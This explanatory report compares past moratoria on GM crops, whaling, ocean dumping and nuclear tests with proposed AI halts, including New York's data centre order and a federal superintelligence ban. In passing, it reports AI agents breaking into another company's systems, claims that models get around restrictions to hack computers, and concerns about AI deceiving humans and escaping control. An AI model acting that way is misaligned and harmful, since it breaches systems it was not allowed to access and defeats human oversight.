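# Government moratoria on AI: what past bans on genetically modified crops, nuclear power and other technologies show about enforcement and durability

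## What is a moratorium, and how does it differ from a ban?

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional prohibition of an activity. Governments have imposed moratoria on commercial whaling, nuclear tests, mining in Antarctica and several kinds of biological research, and some researchers now propose one for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). A ban is a prohibition with no stated end. People who want to lift a ban must get it repealed, whereas a moratorium with an end date expires unless opponents of the activity secure an extension.

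The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant a deferment of payment under an imperial edict. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compared twelve moratoria from the mid-twentieth century onwards, seven from diplomacy and five from contested science. No earlier study had drawn on more than two. The paper left out proposals that never took effect, so its cases show how moratoria fare once adopted, but not how often campaigns for them succeed.

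Herzog and Parson call a moratorium "intermediate between consent and prohibition", and their cases show that it can end in either. The United States and Mexico froze drilling along part of their sea border, then opened the area in 2014 under a treaty on shared oil and gas. Molecular biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them the next year under new safety rules. The parties to the London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, suspended the dumping of radioactive waste in 1983 and prohibited it in 1993.

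A measure's name is a poor guide to whether it is a moratorium or a ban. The ETC Group, which campaigns against deliberate modification of the climate, used the two words interchangeably for its own proposal. The 1993 prohibition on radioactive dumping is plainly a ban, yet it comes up for review every 25 years. Provisional measures also tend to become long-lasting. The International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits to zero from 1986, with a reassessment due after a scientific report in 1990, and the moratorium was still in place when Herzog and Parson wrote. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, people also later describe moratoria as stricter than their terms. Its example is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which only invited governments to consider guidance against climate engineering and made an exception for some small experiments.

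A moratorium can also exist de facto, without a law declaring it, when officials withhold approvals or funds. US rules of 1975 required an Ethics Advisory Board to review federally funded research on embryos. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, leaving no board to approve the research, which stalled. Congress replaced this de facto moratorium with an explicit prohibition in 1985. The European Union's halt on new genetically modified crops around the turn of the century was also de facto, and the EU officially maintained that no moratorium had ever existed.

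### Scope, actors and termination conditions

Herzog and Parson describe any moratorium by three elements: its scope, the actors who adopt it and are bound by it, and the conditions that end it.

The scope of a moratorium or ban is hard to draft because the activity keeps changing. Precise wording can be out of date within a few years, but a broad scope stops valuable work. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to create human embryos with the same technique for any purpose. Drug companies and research groups fought the bill because it covered medical research as well as the cloning of people, and it died in a filibuster. Several narrower laws elsewhere did not cover techniques that scientists developed later.

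The people who adopt a moratorium may be those it binds. The biologists of 1974 imposed one on themselves, and all of them complied, including those who thought the danger exaggerated. A group that binds itself can usually enforce its rule only by persuasion, whereas a government can use law or funding. But funding restrictions bind only those who depend on the money. When the US restricted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research, privately funded and state-funded work continued throughout.

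Termination conditions come in four kinds:

- **Duration.** The treaty between the United States and Mexico barred drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of the new boundary for ten years, a term the two countries later extended to 2014.
- **An external event.** President Clinton extended the US moratorium on nuclear tests until a treaty prohibiting all tests entered into force, which had still not happened in 2016.
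- **A decision procedure.** The International Whaling Commission can raise its catch limits from zero by a three-quarters majority.
- **A combination.** The 1991 protocol on Antarctica suspends mining for fifty years, after which its parties may hold a review conference. It also contains a "walk-out" clause: if a proposed amendment to set up a mining regime fails to enter into force within three years, any party may withdraw and start mining after two more.

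A moratorium can outlast its original end date. In 1994 trade negotiators suspended one kind of intellectual-property complaint for five years, and governments have since extended the suspension repeatedly without substantive discussion. An external condition can also be too vague to settle when a moratorium ends. The Overshoot Commission, an international panel on climate risk, proposed a moratorium on large-scale climate engineering that would last until there was enough knowledge and an adequate system of governance. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defends this wording, arguing that nobody can codify the standard in advance. That may be right, but then the end of the moratorium depends on when some person or body decides that knowledge is "enough".

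The same difficulty arises for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty; they mainly regulate how a single state may leave. Of the possible conditions for ending an AI agreement, a fixed term is the easiest to verify, but its expiry is not evidence that the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is a better guide to the danger but is harder for rival states to agree on. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation drafts the conditions for easing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke also distinguishes relaxation, which raises a limit by a step, from termination, which removes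 it, so an AI agreement could loosen gradually without ever formally ending.

### Three purposes

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria into three types by purpose, and a moratorium's purpose strongly affects what could end it.

*Risk-management moratoria* pause an activity to allow time to understand and control its dangers. Their supporters believe that the activity could do severe harm, that nobody understands or controls the danger well enough, and that continuing makes matters worse. In the gene-splicing pause, the model case, scientists graded experiments by estimated danger, matched each grade to laboratory precautions, and relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared hazards failed to appear. Such a moratorium must still allow the research needed to measure the risk. This was straightforward for gene splicing, where the main worry was a leak from a laboratory, but it is much harder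 when the informative experiment is a smaller version of the dangerous one, as in climate engineering and, apparently, in AI.

*Principled-conflict moratoria* are partial victories for people who think an activity is wrong in itself. No risk assessment will satisfy them, and they would prefer a ban but lack the votes for one. The only pure example among the twelve is the US suspension of funding for research on embryos and fetuses. Herzog and Parson expect pure cases to be rare because principled opponents usually need allies with other motives.

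*Bargaining moratoria* suspend something each party is tempted to do that would wreck a negotiation. Mexico's state oil company lacked the technology for deep-water drilling, and Mexico feared that US firms would drain shared reservoirs from their own side of the border. A freeze on drilling removed that fear while the two governments worked out how to share the reservoirs.

Many real cases combine these motives, and the combination can determine how long the measure lasts, because evidence of safety ends a moratorium only if danger was the reason for it. Governments justified the whaling moratorium partly by uncertainty about whale numbers. When the International Whaling Commission's scientists reported in 1990 that some stocks could sustain a hunt, opponents of whaling declined to lift the moratorium, because many of them objected to killing whales at any population size.

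A halt on AI would probably mix all three. The usual argument for one is risk management. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. That risk tempts states to keep going, and a bargaining moratorium exists to remove the temptation. Some advocates hold that nobody should ever build AI above a certain level of capability, which amounts to a ban.

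### Where AI could be stopped

Developers create an AI model through *training*, in which a program processes very large collections of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. The finished model is a file of these weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both training and inference use *compute*, or computing power, which engineers measure in operations or in chips. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, especially at the frontier, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

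A government could intervene at five stages: the supply of chips, the data centres that house them, the training of models, the release of their weights, and their use. It would have to watch far more people at the last stages than at the earlier ones.

Chip supply has the fewest actors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. These stages are *chokepoints*, meaning they have so few actors that a government can control the whole supply through them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline a moratorium on making new AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt, but their reasoning about *verification*, or checking that those bound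 by a rule obey it, is easy to follow. Chip factories are huge, costly and fragile, and satellite images and electricity use would show whether one was running. The plan's weakness is that it comes too late to affect chips already sold.

Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of those AI chips, weighted by performance. Inspectors could visit these sites and count the chips with existing methods. Finding the remaining chips is harder. Devices built into chips could report their location, but Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that these were still far from ready.

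The usual proposal for the training stage is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above such a threshold, on the reasoning that it is better to act before a powerful model exists. The difference in scale between training a model and running it supports this reasoning. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model.

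Control becomes much weaker once a model's weights exist. The weights of the leading open models, whose developers publish the file, take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer publishes a dangerous model small enough to run on unmonitored machines, preventing its use could be effectively impossible. Keeping the weights secret provides limited protection, because ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, and a state has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. Stopping the model's use would then require monitoring even small groups of chips.

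A halt on development is very different from a halt on deployment. It stops anyone from training more capable models but can leave existing ones in service. Barnett favours this form partly because people would keep the AI they already depend on, which makes the halt politically easier. A development halt would probably also have to restrict some research, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute.

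A halt on deployment withdraws a finished model from users, and it can be quick when one company holds the weights. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its strongest models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored them in stages by July 1 after adding a new safeguard. The order restricted access to the models but not the training of new ones. The Commerce Department issued it as an export-control directive, but did not publish it or state its legal basis. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains when operation may resume.

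Zweifel-Keegan's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* describes a proposed "moratorium" on state AI laws that would pause regulation rather than AI itself. Later US proposals to override those laws would do the same.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to any attempt to stop an activity or technology, whether it involves whales, seeds, reactors or computer chips: what did the measure stop, who could detect a breach, how much did violators earn, what was the penalty, and what ended the measure? The likelihood of detection and the size of the penalty together determine the expected punishment for a breach. Where the reward is larger than that and there are many buyers, a *black market*, or trade in the prohibited good or service, is likely to form.

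Herzog and Parson describe a 1983 moratorium that suspended all disposal of radioactive waste at sea. Detection was poor. The Soviet Union officially denied dumping, but a 1993 report disclosed that it had done so routinely. Breaking the moratorium saved the cost of processing waste on land and carried no legal penalty. When Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons into the Sea of Japan in October 1993 and Greenpeace accused it of breaking international law, the Russian environment minister replied that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it.

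Pressure from outside the agreement worked better. Britain had planned to keep dumping but stopped because its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. In November 1993 the parties turned the moratorium into a ban, even though an expert panel had found no evidence of significant harm after six years of study. Russia at first said it would continue dumping, but changed its plans after Japan promised to help pay for a processing plant in eastern Russia. It formally accepted the ban in 2005.

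## Which AI moratoria are in force or proposed?

By early December 2026, no government had stopped the training of frontier AI. Apart from bans on particular AI services, the moratoria in force restrict data centre construction in parts of the United States. The proposals to stop frontier AI itself are several bills in the US Congress, a bill in Britain and a lawsuit in California.

### Data centres

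On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centres. It bars the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary environmental permits (those it can choose whether to grant) for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education are among the exemptions, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order covers expansions as well as new buildings, but Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* points out that it does not prohibit data centres as such. Existing ones can keep running, and a developer that already has all its permits can still build.

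Few moratoria would be easier to enforce than this one. A 50-megawatt data centre needs a large site and a large grid connection, so nobody can build one in secret, and the department enforces the rule by not signing permits.

News reports such as *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) described a one-year moratorium. One year is Hochul's own estimate, and Foley & Lardner found no fixed deadline in the order. The moratorium ends when the Department of Public Service completes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water supply, air quality and nearby communities, so it will last longer if the study is late.

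Hochul's stated reasons were rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources. She did not cite the dangers of AI models. Data centres are putting pressure on New York's grid. By May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them, the equivalent of 240 data centres at the order's threshold, and more than 8 of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*.

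The state legislature had already gone further. On June 4 it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The act would stop state permits for one year, with a threshold of only 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It would also add obligations for data centres to several state laws, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, and these would remain after the year ends. A governor acting alone can revoke an executive order but cannot repeal an act.

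Hochul issued the order instead of signing the act. Hodgson Russ's *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* predicted that she would veto the act by the end of the year. As of December 2, the act had not yet reached her. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

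Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026 that would have been the first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Mills accepted the general case for a pause but objected that the bill did not exempt a data centre planned at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, where the project had local support. Her veto over a single project suggests that state moratoria are vulnerable to the interests of places that stand to gain from the investment.

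Counties and cities in most US states have also adopted moratoria. Inside Climate News reported that one Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026. Local governments enforce these measures through zoning and building permits, so each one binds only developers who want to build in that county or city.

### A national building moratorium as a lever

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill on March 25, 2026, that would stop construction of new data centres across the United States. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him. Unlike New York's order, the bill concerns AI safety. According to its full title, printed in the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), the moratorium would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

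Such a law would end the construction halt only if it also "expressly terminates the moratorium", in the words quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress could repeal the moratorium without this clause, but the clause would stop an agency or a court from deciding that some modest AI law had met the condition. The halt is meant to give the industry a reason to want legislation. In the meantime, developers could keep training models in their existing data centres.

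### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders's second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence, which generally means AI far more capable than people, and impose a moratorium on other advanced AI. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

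The sponsors have already changed the ban's central definition. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or easily modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording would arguably have covered models already on sale. The later wording is narrower but still hard to apply, because a model may outperform the average adult on most written tasks and lose to specialists on many of them. The result also depends on how someone divides cognitive work into tasks.

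A system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers.

The bill lists lesser abilities of this kind as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this list may matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, the bill names six, and nobody may develop,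 possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them.

The first of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the models leading companies develop today. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

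Reason's conclusion is probably right, though a court could exempt current models by reading "automate" to mean doing all of the research without people. A developer facing prison would not want to rely on that reading. If Reason is right, the permanent ban would apply to much of what the temporary moratorium covers, because a frontier model with a listed trait could never qualify for approval unless its developer removed the trait. The sponsors seem to have removal in mind, since their summary gives a new agency the job of supervising it. Because the ban uses the word "possess", anyone who had downloaded the weights of an open model could also be in breach if that model turned out to have one of the traits.

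The moratorium in the same bill has a much clearer scope. Stan reports that it applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. Developers can count operations far more easily than they can tell whether a model might disempower humanity. But as training methods improve, equally capable systems will need less compute, and more of them will fall below the threshold.

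The moratorium would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

Meeting this termination condition would require Congress to fund the department and the president to appoint its leaders, and either might not want to. An understaffed AI department could prolong the moratorium, much as the lapse of the Ethics Advisory Board stalled embryo research. A president who disliked the moratorium could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing clear but weak rules.

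Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and their summary also includes a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not need to prove that a developer meant to build a forbidden system, which makes the vagueness of the precursor list more serious.

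The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, which he thinks might attract Republicans. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The shorter bill would still need to define that term, which the September text uses once without a definition.

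Britain has a similar proposal. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both countries to ban superintelligent AI, prompted by fear that powerful systems will escape human control. A British ban would reach further than the size of the country's AI industry suggests, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

### Powers to block or slow a model

Other American bills would let the government stop particular models without halting the whole field. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies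 and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

By December 4 there were three more developed proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three have the same basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models.

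Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest rule on release, as it would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. The bill declares no moratorium, but there would be one in practice if the regulator approved nothing. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration's June order to Anthropic had already shown that it could get models withdrawn. MONITOR would add a statute, with a procedure that developers could know in advance.

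The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a slowdown. Its sponsors, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

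Such a speed limit needs an agreed measure of capability, which is hard to establish. Models improve at different rates on different tasks, and a developer could limit progress only on the tasks being measured. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months, a long time in this field. The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

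Unlike a moratorium, these powers don't need a condition for ending them, because each decision concerns one model or one developer. A developer could in principle fix the fault in a blocked model and win approval. This probably explains some of the powers' political appeal, since a legislator can vote for the power to stop a dangerous model without deciding in advance that development should stop.

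### The lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Congress had not done so. The nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. As evidence, they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

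If the plaintiffs won, the court would issue an injunction and enforce it by punishing violations as contempt. The injunction would bind the defendants but not their competitors, including every Chinese developer. Like legislators, the judge would have to define which models count as the most advanced, and would also have to decide what, if anything, the companies could do to get the order lifted. Those limits make the suit a poor substitute for legislation. The suit could still force the companies to explain under oath how their public warnings fit with their plans.

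### The arguments

Supporters of a halt rely heavily on the industry's own statements. Sanders argues that if company leaders admit they are losing control of their systems, it is irresponsible to let them build stronger ones. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the superintelligence bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

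The heads of the companies have offered more conditional support. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down. Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei's support also depended on other countries slowing down. Neither of Sanders's bills meets that condition. These statements are better evidence of support for an international agreement than for a halt by one country.

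The main objection to acting alone is competition with China. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead by a lot. If the lead is that large, the country could pause for some time without losing it, so his claim weakens the case against a short moratorium but not the case against a permanent one. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, makes a similar distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He opposes a permanent and unilateral ban but thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary.

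Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal. He replies that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not cover what China would do during a US pause. Sanders addresses China more directly, comparing the problem to Cold War arms control and urging Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and researchers have already drafted such an agreement.

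Opponents also warn that companies will move. How much this matters depends on which activity a government is trying to stop. Under New York's order, a developer that wants to train its next model can use any data centre already running in the state or build a new one in Ohio. The federal data-centre bill would prevent it from building anywhere in the country but would let it train on chips already installed. The moratorium in the superintelligence bill would let it build any number of data centres but forbid it to train a model above the threshold in any of them.

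If a planned data centre moves from New York to Ohio, New York loses jobs and tax revenue but protects its grid and water, which was the purpose of the order. The move does not reduce the danger from AI models. The environmental study that ends New York's moratorium would not have to cover that danger either, so state officials could find that the grid can handle the demand and resume issuing permits, regardless of what the models could do by then.

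A laboratory that moves abroad defeats the purpose of a halt on training. If it left California to train a forbidden model in another country, it would create the same danger, and US inspectors would no longer have access to it. But it would need many advanced chips, and chip supply is the stage governments can most easily control. Sanders and Casar therefore list export controls among the policies the United States should use to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence.

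## What did Europe's halt on genetically modified crops achieve?

From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union (EU) approved almost no new genetically modified (GM) products, although no law required it to stop. A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered, usually by inserting one from another species, to give it a trait such as resistance to insects or tolerance of a weedkiller. The halt kept new varieties out of European fields and cut US maize exports to the EU by more than 90%, but it did little to settle whether the crops were dangerous. It ended once the EU had strict labelling rules, and some European countries still refuse to grow GM crops.

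### A halt without a law

A 1990 directive required a licence to sell any GM crop in the EU, whether for planting or as imported food or feed. An applicant needed an environmental risk assessment, a review in the country where it first wanted to sell the crop, and approval by the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the Council, where ministers of the member states vote. Council approval required a qualified majority, a large majority of votes weighted roughly by population, so a minority of governments could stop a licence by not voting for it.

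The directive also contained a safeguard clause, which let a government keep an approved crop out of its territory if it had "justifiable" grounds to think the crop endangered health or the environment. Some governments began blocking approved products in 1997, according to *Chronology*, a Canadian government timeline.

In June 1999 environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise the directive. *EU agrees on tougher GM food control* (Castle, 1999) reported that France asked for a formal moratorium, but the ministers refused after Britain objected that it would be illegal. Twelve of the fifteen governments signed declarations instead. Herzog and Parson write that all twelve announced plans to suspend approvals, but the declarations, reproduced in eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), made two different commitments. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg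 said they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability (records that follow a product along the supply chain). The other seven promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach", with no approvals until a product was shown not to harm health or the environment.

Despite its milder tone, the second declaration set a condition that was much harder to meet than the labelling law sought in the first, because nobody can prove the absence of all harm. In practice the first declaration mattered more, because its five signatories had enough votes to block any licence on their own.

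Sources date the start of the halt to either 1998 or 1999. The EU authorised 18 GM products between 1994 and October 1998 and then stopped, so the United States and Canada dated the halt from that month. Others date it from the declarations of June 1999. A Commission spokesman told Castle that by then no application had won a qualified majority for a year and 11 were waiting. By January 2004, 22 were waiting.

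The EU had a legal reason to deny that there was a moratorium, since the directive obliged its governments to process applications. In 1999 the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said he expected a moratorium in practice but added that "legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999). Officials did not always deny it. On May 12, 2003 the health commissioner, David Byrne, predicted that "the moratorium will be history" before any trade panel could hear a case about it. The next day the trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, dismissed talk of a "so-called 'moratorium'". A US government statement carried by Times Higher Education (2003) quoted both remarks.

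### The case at the World Trade Organization

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. WTO rules on food safety and plant health let a country restrict imports to protect people or the environment, provided that its measures are based on science and its approval procedures run without "undue delay". The WTO panel hearing the case was supposed to report within six months, but it took two and a half years from the appointment of its members because the parties kept asking for more time and the panel consulted scientific experts.

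The panel issued its ruling on September 29, 2006. According to the WTO's summary (2006), it found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. It also found that the halt had caused undue delay, both in general and for 24 of the 27 products the complainants named. The panel ruled against the safeguard bans in six countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) as well, because none was based on a proper risk assessment.

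The panel rejected most of the other complaints. It ruled on delay and missing paperwork and did not decide whether the crops were safe. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* notes that the panel also did not examine whether the EU may require approval before a GM product goes on sale, because the complainants had not raised the point. Nor did the panel say whether the moratorium was over. It told the EU to correct the measure "if, and to the extent that" it still existed, in the words quoted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network critical of the WTO. The EU lost because it had kept applicants waiting without a decision. A licensing system for AI models could stall in the same way, and delay would probably be a developer's most natural legal complaint.

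The ruling changed very little. The EU did not appeal, and it did not have to alter its approval system, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010). Canada and the EU moved the compliance deadline six times before settling in July 2009, and Argentina settled the following March. Both countries accepted twice-yearly meetings about biotechnology. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008 but agreed a month later to suspend the proceedings. The Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the dispute as pending on its case page, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

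The six national bans were especially hard to overturn. In June 2005, while the case was under way, the Commission asked ministers to lift national bans on approved products, but the ministers upheld them (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Environment Council*, 2005).

The halt ended after the EU met the condition that the five governments had set in 1999. It adopted labelling and traceability rules in July 2003, the rules took effect in April 2004, and the first new approval followed in May. The ruling came more than two years later, so it cannot have ended the halt, though the complaint may have made the EU act sooner.

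### Imports resumed, but planting hardly did

The 2003 rules require a label on any food or feed with more than 0.9 percent GM content, even if processing has removed every detectable trace, and firms must keep records at each step from farm to consumer. The EU also changed the procedure that had allowed the deadlock. A central body, the European Food Safety Authority, now assesses the risks, and the Commission can approve a product if ministers fail to act within three months.

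The first product approved under the new system was Bt-11, a maize for human consumption from the Swiss company Syngenta. By December 2010 the EU counted 34 GM products authorised since the WTO panel's creation, though the WTO (2010) also recorded an American complaint that approvals had stopped again that August. Almost all of these decisions concerned imports. As of April 2010 the EU had approved only two GM varieties for planting in twelve years: MON810, an insect-resistant maize, in 1998, and Amflora, a potato for industrial starch, in 2010. In 2009 farmers worldwide planted 134 million hectares of GM crops, nearly half of them in the United States.

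European livestock nevertheless eat a lot of GM feed. The Congressional Research Service names the United States, Argentina and Brazil as the EU's main feed suppliers, and in 2009 GM varieties covered 91 percent of the US soybean area and 85 percent of the US maize area. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no GM label.

About a decade after the halt ended, nine countries were still blocking the planting of GM crops. They had to defend their bans as health or environmental measures, a claim that had failed at the WTO. A 2015 EU directive, outlined in the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2014), lets member states restrict or prohibit the growing of an approved GM crop for other reasons, including socioeconomic ones. A government that uses this right no longer has to show that the crop is risky. Because the right covers only cultivation, foreign grain exporters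 also have less reason to object.

The newest law covers a different technology, gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding any from another species. The European Court of Justice had ruled that edited plants fell under the old GM rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, adopted on June 17, 2026, divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants are those that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants are exempt from the GM rules, although their seed must carry a label. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment. Negotiators agreed that plants with resistance to herbicides or pests could not enter Category 1, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*. Edited plants remain under the old rules until the regulation starts to apply on July 17, 2028, according to the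 European Commission.

Crops with genes from other species, which is what the governments of 1999 were arguing about, get no relief from the new regulation.

### Why the halt was easy to enforce

A seed company makes money from a new variety by selling it openly to many farmers, and an unlicensed variety cannot go into a catalogue. The companies with the technology also sold other products in Europe, so launching one crop illegally would have put their existing business at risk. Regulators only had to leave applications unsigned, as with New York's order on data centres, and did not have to search for offenders.

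Laboratories could test shipments at the border for the inserted gene. The EU had approved some GM maize, but the United States also grew varieties that the EU had not approved. American farmers and merchants do not keep GM and conventional grain apart, so any cargo might contain those varieties. Exporters gave up most of the trade, and their annual maize sales to the EU fell from an average of about $300 million in the three years before the halt to less than a tenth of that.

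But the main reason for the lack of a black market was probably that few Europeans wanted the product. Murphy and Levidow's *Introduction* describes how large retailers responded to public protests by removing GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. Politicians imposed the halt afterwards. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, very few GM-labelled foods, if any, were on sale in the EU in 2005. A farmer who smuggled in seed would have taken a legal risk to grow a crop that many buyers refused. In Brazil and India, where farmers had more to gain, many planted banned seed.

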